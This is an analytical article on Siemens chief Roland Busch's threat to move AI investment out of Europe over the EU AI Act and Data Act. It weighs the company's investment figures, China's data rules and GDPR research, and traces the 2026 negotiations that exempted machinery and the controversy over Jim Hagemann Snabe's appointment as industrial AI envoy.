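The Data Act protects users in the EU, wherever Siemens trains its models. Siemens needs a customer's agreement to train a model on readings from that customer's lathe in Bavaria, even if it does the training in Seattle. The Act does not require a contract for readings from a lathe Siemens sold in Ohio, including when the model is trained in Munich.

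The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, by contrast applies to a company's offices in the EU even when they handle data about people elsewhere. A Munich team that studies how named workers in Ohio operate their machines must therefore comply with it, while a separate American subsidiary doing the same work generally need not. This gives Siemens a legal reason to move some research, but only research that requires identifying the workers, and most fault detection does not require this.

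The two laws could still affect location indirectly, by making European sales less profitable. Suppose a monitoring system costs €4 million to develop and Siemens expects it to earn €5 million in the United States and €3 million in Europe. Even if compliance costs €600,000, DIGITALEUROPE's upper estimate, Siemens should sell it in both places. If it would earn only €500,000 in Europe, Siemens should not sell it there, but could still develop it in Munich for American customers.

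Delay may matter more than this cost. Engineers often work closely with the first customers of a new system, because those customers find the faults. If European buyers have to wait a year for an assessment, Siemens might launch in the United States and put the engineers there. This is the most convincing link between the rules and Busch's threat. The argument applies mainly to high-risk systems, and Siemens has not said how many of its AI products are in that class.

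### Machine data outside Europe

Siemens claimed in its June paper that competitors outside Europe "freely use" product data to train AI. This is legally wrong for machines in Europe. A Chinese company that sells a lathe to a Bavarian workshop needs the same contract to use the lathe's data as a German company would, and must give the workshop the same access to that data. The claim is closer to the truth for machines elsewhere, but Siemens has the same freedom there, subject to local law and what its customers have agreed to.

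The Data Act can nevertheless put European manufacturers at a disadvantage, because they tend to have a larger share of their machines in Europe. If two compressor makers have each sold 1,000 machines, the European one might have 700 in the EU and the Asian one 200. If the owners of a quarter of the EU machines then refuse to let the manufacturer train on their data, the European company loses data from 175 machines and the Asian company loses data from 50. Siemens sells all over the world, so it would suffer less than a medium-sized German firm that sells mostly in Europe.

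Enforcement could widen the gap because an authority can inspect a manufacturer in Stuttgart more easily than one in Shenzhen, and a training dataset is hard to examine from outside. If Siemens could show that foreign rivals were ignoring the rules on European machines, it would have a good argument for loosening the Data Act, but also for enforcing it better.

Changing the Data Act might recover the 175 machines, but moving the training to Seattle would not. A European research team would benefit from the change as much as an American one.

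### Where Siemens was already investing

Busch told investors in November 2025 that Siemens increases its investment where growth is particularly fast. "We grow where markets grow," he said in the speech, which Siemens published. He did not mention EU regulation as a reason for focusing on the United States, China and India.

The table combines the growth forecasts from that event, later sales figures from Siemens' *Press Call Q3 FY2026*, and some investments Siemens has publicised.

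| | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly growth of Siemens's markets over five years | About 6% | Nearly 4% | Not stated |
| Siemens's revenue growth, April to June 2026 | 11% (all the Americas) | 10% (all of Asia and Australia) | 6% (with the Middle East and Africa) |
| Investments | Nearly $1 billion in two years, plus two large software companies | 26 products for the Chinese market and a wider partnership with Alibaba | €500 million campus in Erlangen and €250 million upgrade of a train factory in Munich |

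Market growth explains only part of Busch's choice of countries for AI investment. Siemens expected its markets worldwide to grow by about 6 percent a year, with the United States at that average and China below it. India had the highest forecast of the three, at more than 7 percent, but Busch left it out of his threat.

The amounts in the last row are also hard to compare. The American figure, nearly $1 billion or about €830 million at the exchange rate Bloomberg used, included more manufacturing of electrical products. The two German projects add up to €750 million, but Siemens did not present them as its total investment in the country. Neither figure shows how much went to AI. Some AI work was going to Germany. At the CES trade fair in January 2026, Siemens and the American chipmaker Nvidia chose Siemens's electronics factory in Erlangen as the first model for a factory run largely by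 AI.

Siemens paid roughly $15 billion, about 12 times the size of the AI programme, for two US software companies. Altair, in Michigan, makes simulation software, and Dotmatics, in Boston, makes software for scientific research. In *Rede von Roland Busch zur ordentlichen Hauptversammlung der Siemens AG*, Busch (2026) described this spending to shareholders as an investment in software and AI. Siemens completed both purchases in 2025, before the Data Act began to apply.

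Siemens has to make acquisitions where suitable companies are for sale. Looser European rules might help a German company like Altair grow over the next 20 years, but they could not have produced one for Siemens to buy in 2025. Siemens told Bloomberg in April that it was still looking for acquisitions in simulation, AI and anything else to do with data processing. If most of the suitable companies are American, much of its money will keep going to the United States whatever the EU does.

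### Where the €1 billion might be going

The best clue to where the AI billion will go came five months before the threat, when an analyst asked at the November 2025 event how the programme would affect Siemens's profits. According to a transcript, *Q4 2025 Siemens AG Earnings Call and Business Update*, Busch answered that the investment ran across the whole company and included an "increment" of more than €100 million, particularly for the team being built by Vasi Philomin, who was expanding the Seattle centre. Busch said the rest was part of the existing research and development budget.

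Most of the €1 billion was probably not new money. Busch did not say whether the €100 million increase was annual or total. An annual increase would add about €300 million over the three-year programme, a little under a third of the €1 billion, while a total increase of €100 million would be about a tenth.

In April, Bloomberg reported Busch as saying that most of the billion would go to the United States. That means more than €500 million, so even if Siemens spent the whole increase in Seattle, it would have to find at least another €200 million or so in its existing American budgets, or move that much there. Siemens runs its industrial software business from Plano, Texas, where it acquired the software company UGS in 2007, and it may have counted AI work that its American programmers were going to do anyway. If so, Busch's statement would be true but would be little evidence of the AI Act's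 effect on where Siemens invests.

Siemens could also move a sum of this size without changing much else. It spent €6.56 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, according to Stock Analysis' *Siemens Aktiengesellschaft (ETR:SIE)*. Moving €200 million over three years would redirect the equivalent of about 1 percent of that spending each year.

Siemens does not appear to have published a breakdown of its AI investment by country since April. The annual results of 12 November 2026 would have been an obvious occasion for one, but EconoTimes' *Siemens Posts Record Industrial Profit, Sees 9% to 11% Revenue Growth* (2026) gave no split of the AI money, though it covered profits, orders and forecasts in some detail. Busch said that day that AI for industrial applications was the key to growing faster than the company's main markets, according to trend's *Siemens setzt sich nach Rekordjahr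 höhere Ziele* (2026).

*Siemens mit Zahlen* (Schlegel, 2026) reports revenue of €83.4 billion. Profit in the industrial businesses rose 13 percent to a record €13.3 billion, and Siemens raised its target for yearly revenue growth from 6–9 percent to 7–11 percent. European rules were therefore not preventing Siemens as a whole from growing. But Busch's remark about shareholders depends on how much an extra euro of AI spending would earn in Germany compared with Texas, which these figures don't measure.

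### The Beijing summit and China's data rules

Four weeks before the Hanover interview, Siemens held its first "RXD Summit" (for "Real Meets Digital") in Beijing. More than 2,000 customers and partners attended, according to All About Industries. Siemens and the Chinese internet company Alibaba agreed to offer Siemens simulation software through Alibaba's cloud, so that manufacturers could rent the computing power to test designs. Siemens also introduced 26 products developed for China, including controllers, compact motor systems and AI applications for improving production.

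These products continued an existing policy. In November, Busch had cited 18 new automation products for China in the previous year and more than 20 planned for the next. They were meant to be cheaper than Siemens's high-end equipment, and local teams developed them quickly. Siemens would need these products to compete with Chinese suppliers on price and speed even if the EU repealed both laws.

China also has about six million manufacturing companies, and its government is pressing them to adopt AI. Cedrik Neike, the head of Siemens's factory automation division, called the country "a central testing ground" in an interview with the People's Daily, citing its market size, industrial base and pace of innovation. Siemens also hopes to export automation products from China.

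Busch particularly liked a change in China's rules on industrial and machine data. "We want data to flow across borders," he said around the time of the summit, noting that the government had "at least allowed the possibility". Siemens also signed an agreement with the Beijing International Data Exchange, a state-backed data marketplace, to build a system for companies to share industrial data under agreed conditions.

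China strictly controls data exports, and the possibility Busch welcomed is an exception. Chinese law requires a government security assessment before a company sends "important data" abroad, a category that covers data the authorities consider relevant to national security or the economy. In March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs these assessments, exempted data generated in cross-border trade and manufacturing if it contained no personal information or important data. A manufacturer can therefore send ordinary vibration readings from Shanghai to Munich, but officials may later classify some of its data as important.

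The EU has no comparable approval procedure for ordinary machine readings. The Data Act requires cloud providers to guard non-personal data against unlawful access by foreign governments, but a manufacturer with its customer's agreement can normally send readings from Bavaria to Seattle without official approval. Europe was therefore already more liberal than China on moving machine data across borders. Busch was complaining instead about the need for the customer's agreement and the duty to share data with others.

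A company could still prefer China's position, because it may find it easier to deal with one regulator that wants its investment than to negotiate with hundreds of customers. Busch may also have been comparing how the rules were changing, since China was relaxing a restriction while the Data Act had just added new ones.

But Siemens had trouble getting data in China as well. Busch said in Beijing that some Chinese partners were hesitant to share the real factory data that industrial AI models need. He also complained that many large general models had been trained on hardly any industrial data, according to Hannover Messe's *Software stacks, data flows, and production logic are being reorganize* (2026). The Data Act cannot explain the Chinese partners' reluctance. They are presumably afraid that their production methods will reach a competitor, and European factory owners have the same fear.

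This weakens the case that loosening the Data Act would release a large amount of European data. Looser rules would let manufacturers use readings that already reach their servers without needing a new contract, but wouldn't give them data that stay inside a customer's plant, such as records of which parts failed inspection. Those data may be just as valuable for training.

### Customers, partners and tariffs

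Siemens has good reasons unrelated to EU law to have an AI centre in Seattle. Being on the American west coast helps it hire experienced AI engineers and work closely with its partners. Amazon, where Philomin used to work, has its headquarters in Seattle, and Microsoft is nearby. Siemens was developing AI agents with Amazon's cloud business and had built its existing assistant for factory workers with Microsoft. It also works with Nvidia and uses AI from Google and Anthropic to improve its software.

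Demand from data centres is another attraction. Siemens sells the electrical equipment, cooling controls and building systems that data centres need. The company says its data-centre revenue rose 40 percent to €2.9 billion in fiscal 2025, and that it received about €6 billion in new data-centre orders in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. Between July and September 2026, larger data-centre deals, mainly in the United States and Europe, helped raise orders at its Smart Infrastructure division by 40 percent, EconoTimes reported. This demand helps to explain why Siemens would build factories for electrical products in America, but not where it would put a team that writes software for programming controllers.

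Tariffs also tend to affect factories more than software. Governments can tax an imported train or switchboard, but they do not normally tax an AI agent that a customer downloads. Siemens told investors that its factories around the world help it cope with trade barriers, and it is making trains in the United States for a new high-speed line between the Los Angeles area and Las Vegas. Subsidies, which All About Industries also counted among America's attractions, tend to reward factories more than software too.

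Busch named other obstacles in Germany. In the November interview that the Pforzheimer Zeitung printed, he wanted the federal government to reform the labour and energy markets, speed up official procedures and improve training. He also thought Germans had stopped valuing technology. He said people in China ask him what is new, while people in Germany first worry about jobs and harm. He still ranked overregulation as the biggest obstacle, but the others make it harder to attribute an investment decision to two laws.

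Energy prices probably explain little about where Siemens does AI research. Training large models takes a lot of electricity, but Siemens can rent computing power in another country and keep its engineers in Germany. Expensive electricity is a bigger problem for Siemens's customers in industries such as steel and chemicals, who may then have less money for automation.

The robot maker KUKA, based in Augsburg, was also directing more investment to the United States and Asia. Its chief executive, Christoph Schell, explained why in an interview with Bloomberg on 8 April, 12 days before Busch's appeared. He blamed European industrial companies for adopting AI too slowly, and said they had poorly connected factories and old systems and made too little use of their own data. He said companies in the United States and Asia were "more willing to disrupt themselves".

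KUKA sells robots, which were much more exposed to the AI Act's machinery rules than most of Siemens's software. If those rules were the main reason to invest elsewhere, Schell would have had at least as much cause as Busch to say so. Hannover Messe's account of his interview gives only the customers as a reason. One executive's explanation does not settle the matter, and customers may be slow partly because they worry about the rules. But it shows that a German industrial company can make the same decision as Siemens without blaming the EU.

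### Surveys and studies of data protection law

Nobody can yet measure how the AI Act's high-risk duties affect investment, because they do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The available evidence comes from surveys about regulation in general and from research on the GDPR.

The European Investment Bank surveys about 12,000 EU companies every year, and a smaller group in the United States. It asks whether each of several factors is an obstacle to long-term investment. In recent years more than 60 percent of EU companies have said that business regulation is an obstacle. Even more have named uncertainty about the future, a shortage of skilled staff and the cost of energy.

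These answers support Busch's view that regulation is a widespread problem, but not his ranking of it as the biggest. They are limited evidence because companies can name as many obstacles as they like and lose nothing by complaining, and because "regulation" includes building permits and tax forms as well as AI law. The question is also about whether companies invest, not where, and a company that invests less at home does not necessarily invest more abroad.

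Research on the GDPR is more rigorous because it compares what companies did before and after a law. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares venture capital for young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply. If the two would otherwise have followed the same trend, a gap that opened after that date would be an effect of the law. Relative to the United States, the EU had 17.6 percent fewer deals a week after that date, and the average deal raised 39.6 percent less money.

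This is the best evidence for Busch, because investors moved away from European start-ups, at least for a while, even though the GDPR also applies to foreign companies that serve people in Europe. The likely reason is that a young company usually sells at home first, so a European start-up has to follow the European rules immediately, while an American one can put them off until it has grown.

Unlike a typical start-up, Siemens already sells in most countries, has its own lawyers and can develop a product in Germany for American buyers. The study's results are therefore a better guide to how strict AI rules might affect a Munich start-up than to how they would affect Siemens. The study also covered only the first months of the GDPR, when investors may have been waiting to see how strictly authorities would enforce it, and an unrelated boom in American deals would have produced a similar gap.

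In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud provider to study established companies. They found that EU companies reduced their data storage by 26 percent and their data processing by 15 percent, relative to similar American companies. They estimated that the GDPR had affected companies about as much as a 20 percent rise in the cost of data would.

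That result fits Siemens's argument that data rules can make companies use less data, which matters for training AI. It is less useful for predicting where companies invest, since a company that stores less data in Europe has not necessarily moved its engineers. Legislators also intended some of the reduction when they wrote the GDPR, whereas they wrote the Data Act partly to increase the use of machine data. A study of the Data Act could therefore find that the repair firms and start-ups that gain access use more data.

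### Figures that would test the threat

Siemens could make its claim testable by publishing its AI spending by country, starting before the AI Act became law in 2024. If the United States received 60 percent of that spending in both 2023 and 2027, the rules would have had little visible effect, even though Busch would be correct in saying that most of the money was going to America. A rise from 30 to 60 percent would fit his account better, although the purchase of Altair could explain some of it.

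Comparing Siemens's businesses would help separate these causes. The AI Act's product duties never applied directly to trains, but they were going to apply to some AI in factory machinery. If Siemens moved AI work on machinery to the United States but kept similar work on trains in Germany, the AI Act would be a plausible reason. If both moved at the same rate, the reason would more likely be American engineers, partners or customers.

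The July 2026 amendment provides another test, because it removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk duties but kept medical devices there. If those duties were driving investment away, some of the money for AI in machinery should return to Europe over the next few years. If it does not, Siemens could argue that it is still waiting for the more important reform, since the Data Act's contract requirement has not changed. It could support that argument by naming a project it had planned for Germany and then moved, and showing how much of the difference in expected profit came from each law.

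## Did the threat change EU law?

Seventeen days after Bloomberg published the interview, EU negotiators agreed to take machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk requirements. Busch's threat probably had little influence on that decision. The European Parliament already wanted a much wider exemption, German industry had been asking for one since 2025, and Chancellor Merz had publicly backed the request the evening before the interview appeared. The threat may have helped Germany win over other governments in the last two weeks of talks, but the order of events isn't enough to establish whether it did.

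| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the AI omnibus |
| March 2026 | Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have their negotiating positions; Parliament wants to move all twelve product laws out of Section A |
| 19 April | Merz promises in Hanover to seek an exemption for industrial AI |
| 20 April | Bloomberg publishes the Busch interview |
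| 22–23 April | The Council refuses to weaken the rules for industrial AI |
| 28 April | Twelve hours of talks fail |
| 7 May | Negotiators agree to exempt machinery alone |
| 13 May | Member states' ambassadors approve the deal |
| 16 June | Parliament adopts it |
| 24 July | The law appears in the EU's Official Journal |
| 27 July | The law enters into force |

### What industry and Berlin wanted before April

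Parliament adopted its position in March 2026, before Busch spoke in Hanover, and it was close to what German industry had already requested. In June 2025 the German digital association Bitkom (2025) warned that the AI Act would most burden industries where Europe had long been strong, such as machinery, cars and medical equipment. That October, *Position Paper on the Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus*, a lobbying paper in the Bundestag's register, asked the EU to write all the high-risk requirements for Section A products into the laws for those products. ZVEI had wanted the same products out of the AI Act since 2025.

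Six months before the interview, the German government was also trying to loosen both of the laws Busch would criticise, the AI Act and the Data Act. The heise online article *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* describes a wish list of more than ten pages that Berlin sent to Brussels in October 2025. The government wanted a one-year delay for the high-risk rules, consistent definitions across the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, and the deletion of entire parts of the Data Act.

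Germany also asked for special treatment for factories in February 2026, in comments on the AI omnibus that the Council of the EU collected from governments. It proposed delaying the rules on marking AI-generated content until August 2027, a year after the original deadline, for generative AI intended exclusively for industrial use. It argued that companies needed more time, particularly when selling to other businesses.

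Other governments were moving in the opposite direction. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* described 226 pages of national comments, which pointed towards a stricter text than the Commission's. But in March, a month before Busch's interview, the EU's heads of state and government asked for an "ambitious" AI omnibus by July, according to the Council of the EU's progress report *Omnibuspakker om forenkling af lovgivningen* (2026).

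Parliament and the Council were already arguing about industrial AI when Busch made his threat. On 16 April, Table.Media reported that Parliament's negotiators had set out their case in an unofficial paper and considered the Council's new offer too small a concession.

### Merz's promise

Opening Hannover Messe on the evening of Sunday, 19 April, Merz said he would press for lighter EU rules on AI and, where possible, try "to exempt industrial AI from the current regulatory straightjacket", in Reuters' translation (2026). heise online wrote that he was meeting demands from industry. The government's own English summary, *Hannover Messe creates solutions for the challenges of the future* (2026), covered his remarks on the benefits of industrial AI but left out the promise.

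Bloomberg published the interview the next day, so Merz cannot have been responding to it. He may well have been responding to Siemens's earlier lobbying on the AI Act.

On the day of the interview, Merz also spoke at an event of "Made for Germany", an investment initiative that Busch had helped to found. In *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz*, Merz (2026) thanked "dear Roland Busch" on behalf of all the founders and said the initiative had grown to well over 100 companies, with more than €800 billion in investment commitments for Germany. Busch was thus representing a campaign to invest in Germany on the same day that he threatened to put AI money elsewhere. A company can build factories in Germany and develop software in America, but Busch's role in the campaign makes it harder to see the threat as a break with Berlin.

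At this event Merz talked about data and did not repeat his promise on the AI Act. He said that German companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, held data that they could use together, and that his government was "open" to changing the General Data Protection Regulation or other rules if that was required. This came close to answering Busch's complaint about machine data, though Merz may not have read the interview. His offer was vaguer than the October wish list, which had named parts of the Data Act to delete.

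### From refusal to agreement

Other governments showed no alarm at the threat that week. On 23 April, three days after the interview, Table.Media reported that the Council had rejected concessions to Parliament and was deliberately heading for an open conflict.

On 28 April, EU countries and lawmakers negotiated for twelve hours without reaching a deal. According to *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (Foo, 2026), the talks stalled because some countries and some lawmakers insisted on exempting industries that already had their own product safety rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of Parliament, complained that European companies that had prepared for the law "now face regulatory chaos".

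Even VDMA seemed to expect defeat at some point in these negotiations, writing in an undated position paper that moving machinery to Section B "now seems increasingly out of reach". It was commenting on a compromise from Cyprus, which was chairing the Council's talks. Cyprus had offered to reduce the overlap with product law and narrow the definition of a safety component. Versions of both ideas are in the final law, so part of what industry gained came from the Council's own attempt at a compromise.

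Germany then had a narrower request. On 30 April, two days after the failed talks, Richter recommended moving only the industrial rules. In early May, Busch and six other chief executives, including those of ASML and Airbus, published their joint appeal for simpler AI rules. On 5 May, Agence Europe named seven governments that still opposed the change.

The ambassadors had the AI omnibus on their agenda for 6 May to prepare for the next round of talks, according to a notice from the Council of the EU. Negotiators met the same day and reached agreement shortly after 4 a.m. the next day. The Council had accepted the exemption for machinery and refused it for the other eleven laws.

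The Council can adopt a law like this with the votes of 15 of the 27 member states, if they represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population, so not every opponent had to change its mind. The ten governments that press reports had named as opponents in April represented about 29 percent of the population, or about 31 percent with Hungary, and they needed more than 35 percent to block the law. But an abstention counts in practice as a vote against, so Germany still had to win over undecided governments. Ambassadors negotiate in private, and any government that changed its position may have done so because of Busch, Merz, the calendar or a concession on something else.

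### Weighing the explanations

Negotiators' public statements point to Germany and to companies in general. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* called the transfer of machinery a key German demand and one of the main sticking points. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told reporters it had been "a major battle". She denied that it was a concession only to Germany, saying that "many European companies have complained" about confusing rules for machines. She had an interest in saying so, since she had wanted to move all twelve laws and would not have wanted the result to look like a favour to one country. Busch's complaint fits her description, but so do the complaints of the 48 associations that ZVEI counted as supporters of its proposal.

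The approaching deadline best explains why negotiators reached a deal in May at all. Without a deal, the first high-risk duties would have applied from 2 August. Bracy wrote in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that this put significant pressure on the negotiators. Finland had warned in February that adding contentious issues to the bill would push its adoption closer to August.

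Machinery makers had more time, because the duties for AI in products were not due until August 2027. The earlier deadline mainly affected the users and makers of other systems, such as recruitment software and AI for power grids. Parliament and the Council both wanted to postpone the duties for those systems, but neither could do so alone. Supporters of an exemption for machinery could therefore hold out for it as the deadline approached, and the Council could insist on conceding only one law out of twelve.

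The German government's campaign, unlike the deadline, explains why that law was the Machinery Regulation rather than, say, the one on toys, because machine building is one of Germany's largest industries. Machinery law also already had some requirements for AI, which made it the easiest of the twelve to defend as a replacement for the AI Act. In its news item on the new law, KAN described the machinery change as an amendment "presented at short notice" that had long been contentious. That is accurate for an exemption covering only machinery, but Parliament's broader version had been under consideration since March.

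The threat could have mattered in the fortnight after 23 April, when German diplomats could have cited it to an undecided government as evidence that the EU's rules were already driving away one of Europe's largest companies. Such arguments tend to be more persuasive with a company's name and a sum of money attached. But German diplomats had plenty of other arguments, and it is hard to find anything in the final deal that only the threat would explain. If Busch had cancelled the interview, Parliament would still have wanted to move twelve laws, Merz would still have made his promise, and the August deadline would have been just as close. But without the German government, the exemption would have lost its most powerful supporter in the Council.

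This assessment could change if minutes of the ambassadors' meetings, or instructions from their capitals, showed that a government had changed its position because of Siemens. In the full headline of *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*, The Next Web made the much stronger claim, without such evidence, that Siemens "helped gut the AI Act". The article also counts Siemens among the companies that lobbied hardest. The record supports describing Siemens as a persistent lobbyist, but "gut" exaggerates the effect of a deal that postponed the high-risk duties and moved one of twelve product laws.

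### What industry did not get

Germany approved the deal on 13 May, although it had hoped for more, Table.Media reported. Parliament adopted the negotiated text on 16 June, according to the Council of the EU. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

Industry groups were lukewarm about the deal. Bitkom (2026) called it a good signal for AI in production and machine building, but said it fell short of what was possible and necessary. DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the exemption for machinery but objected that makers of medical devices would still face two overlapping laws. By its count, 95 percent of these makers are small and medium-sized companies and start-ups. Kai Zenner, who advises a German conservative member of Parliament on digital policy, told Bracy that such "minor steps" would not solve the structural problems of EU digital law.

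The largest gap for Siemens was that the AI omnibus left the Data Act unchanged. Changes to that law were in the slower data omnibus, so the lack of progress by July does not show that governments ignored Busch on this point. The difference in timing shows that the quick result on machinery depended on a bill that was already nearly through the legislative process when he spoke.

### The Snabe appointment

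On 3 June, four weeks after the deal, the Commission named Jim Hagemann Snabe its special envoy for industrial AI, a new advisory post. Snabe, a Dane and former joint chief executive of SAP, has chaired Siemens's supervisory board since 2018. In a German company this board appoints and oversees the executives, so Busch answers to the board that Snabe chairs.

Under the mandate set out in the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, Snabe would advise President von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, without pay until 31 March 2027. His subjects ranged from data centres and chips to the use of AI in different industries, and he was to write a report with recommendations. The Commission said it had checked for conflicts of interest beforehand and found none. Snabe would suspend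 his roles at Google Cloud and the American AI company C3.ai but could stay at Siemens.

Forty-one centre-left members of Parliament, led by the Italian Brando Benifei, asked the Commission to publish its assessment and explain its safeguards. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* that the members argued the interests of "one incumbent company" were not the same as those of European industry, which also includes start-ups, smaller firms and workers. Van Sparrentak told The Next Web that Siemens had fought hard against AI rules for itself and would now help decide how Europe adopts AI.

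Four campaign groups went further on 10 June and asked the Commission to revoke the appointment. Their letter, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), warned of "a clear risk of conflict of interest that cannot be mitigated". It cited two rules: Commissioners must make sure that an adviser's outside activities do not conflict with the job, and EU officials, including special advisers, may not deal with matters in which a personal interest could impair their independence. Besides the envoy's ties to Siemens, the groups objected to his seats on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power for data centres, and the Singaporean investment fund Temasek.

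The Commission answered that Snabe's job was to promote innovation. Its digital spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission was "fully behind the AI Act" and that Snabe was there "for the other side". According to Padovanews' *Hagemann Snabe's Influence on EU Policy*, Regnier also said that the role did not concern legislation. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement that Snabe would contribute to "coherence between technological innovation and the EU's legislative framework". Advice on that subject could easily include the Data Act, which the EU institutions will probably still be negotiating when his term ends.

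The Commission also did not explain why Snabe had to suspend his seat on Google Cloud's advisory board but not his chairmanship of Siemens. On 4 June it spoke of safeguards but gave no details when journalists asked about his links with the technology industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026). In August it told the members of Parliament that it could not release documents from the assessment for privacy reasons, according to Borak's *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser* (2026).

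On 10 September the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry. Transparency International EU, one of the four groups, said the Commission had still not replied to their June letter (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*). The inquiry was narrower than the groups' complaint. According to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026), the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make up for its failure to reply. That request is not a finding that Snabe had a conflict of interest.

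The appointment came too late to explain the exemption for machinery, and the Commission did not present it as a response to Busch, but the appointment suggests that his threat had not damaged Siemens's standing in Brussels.
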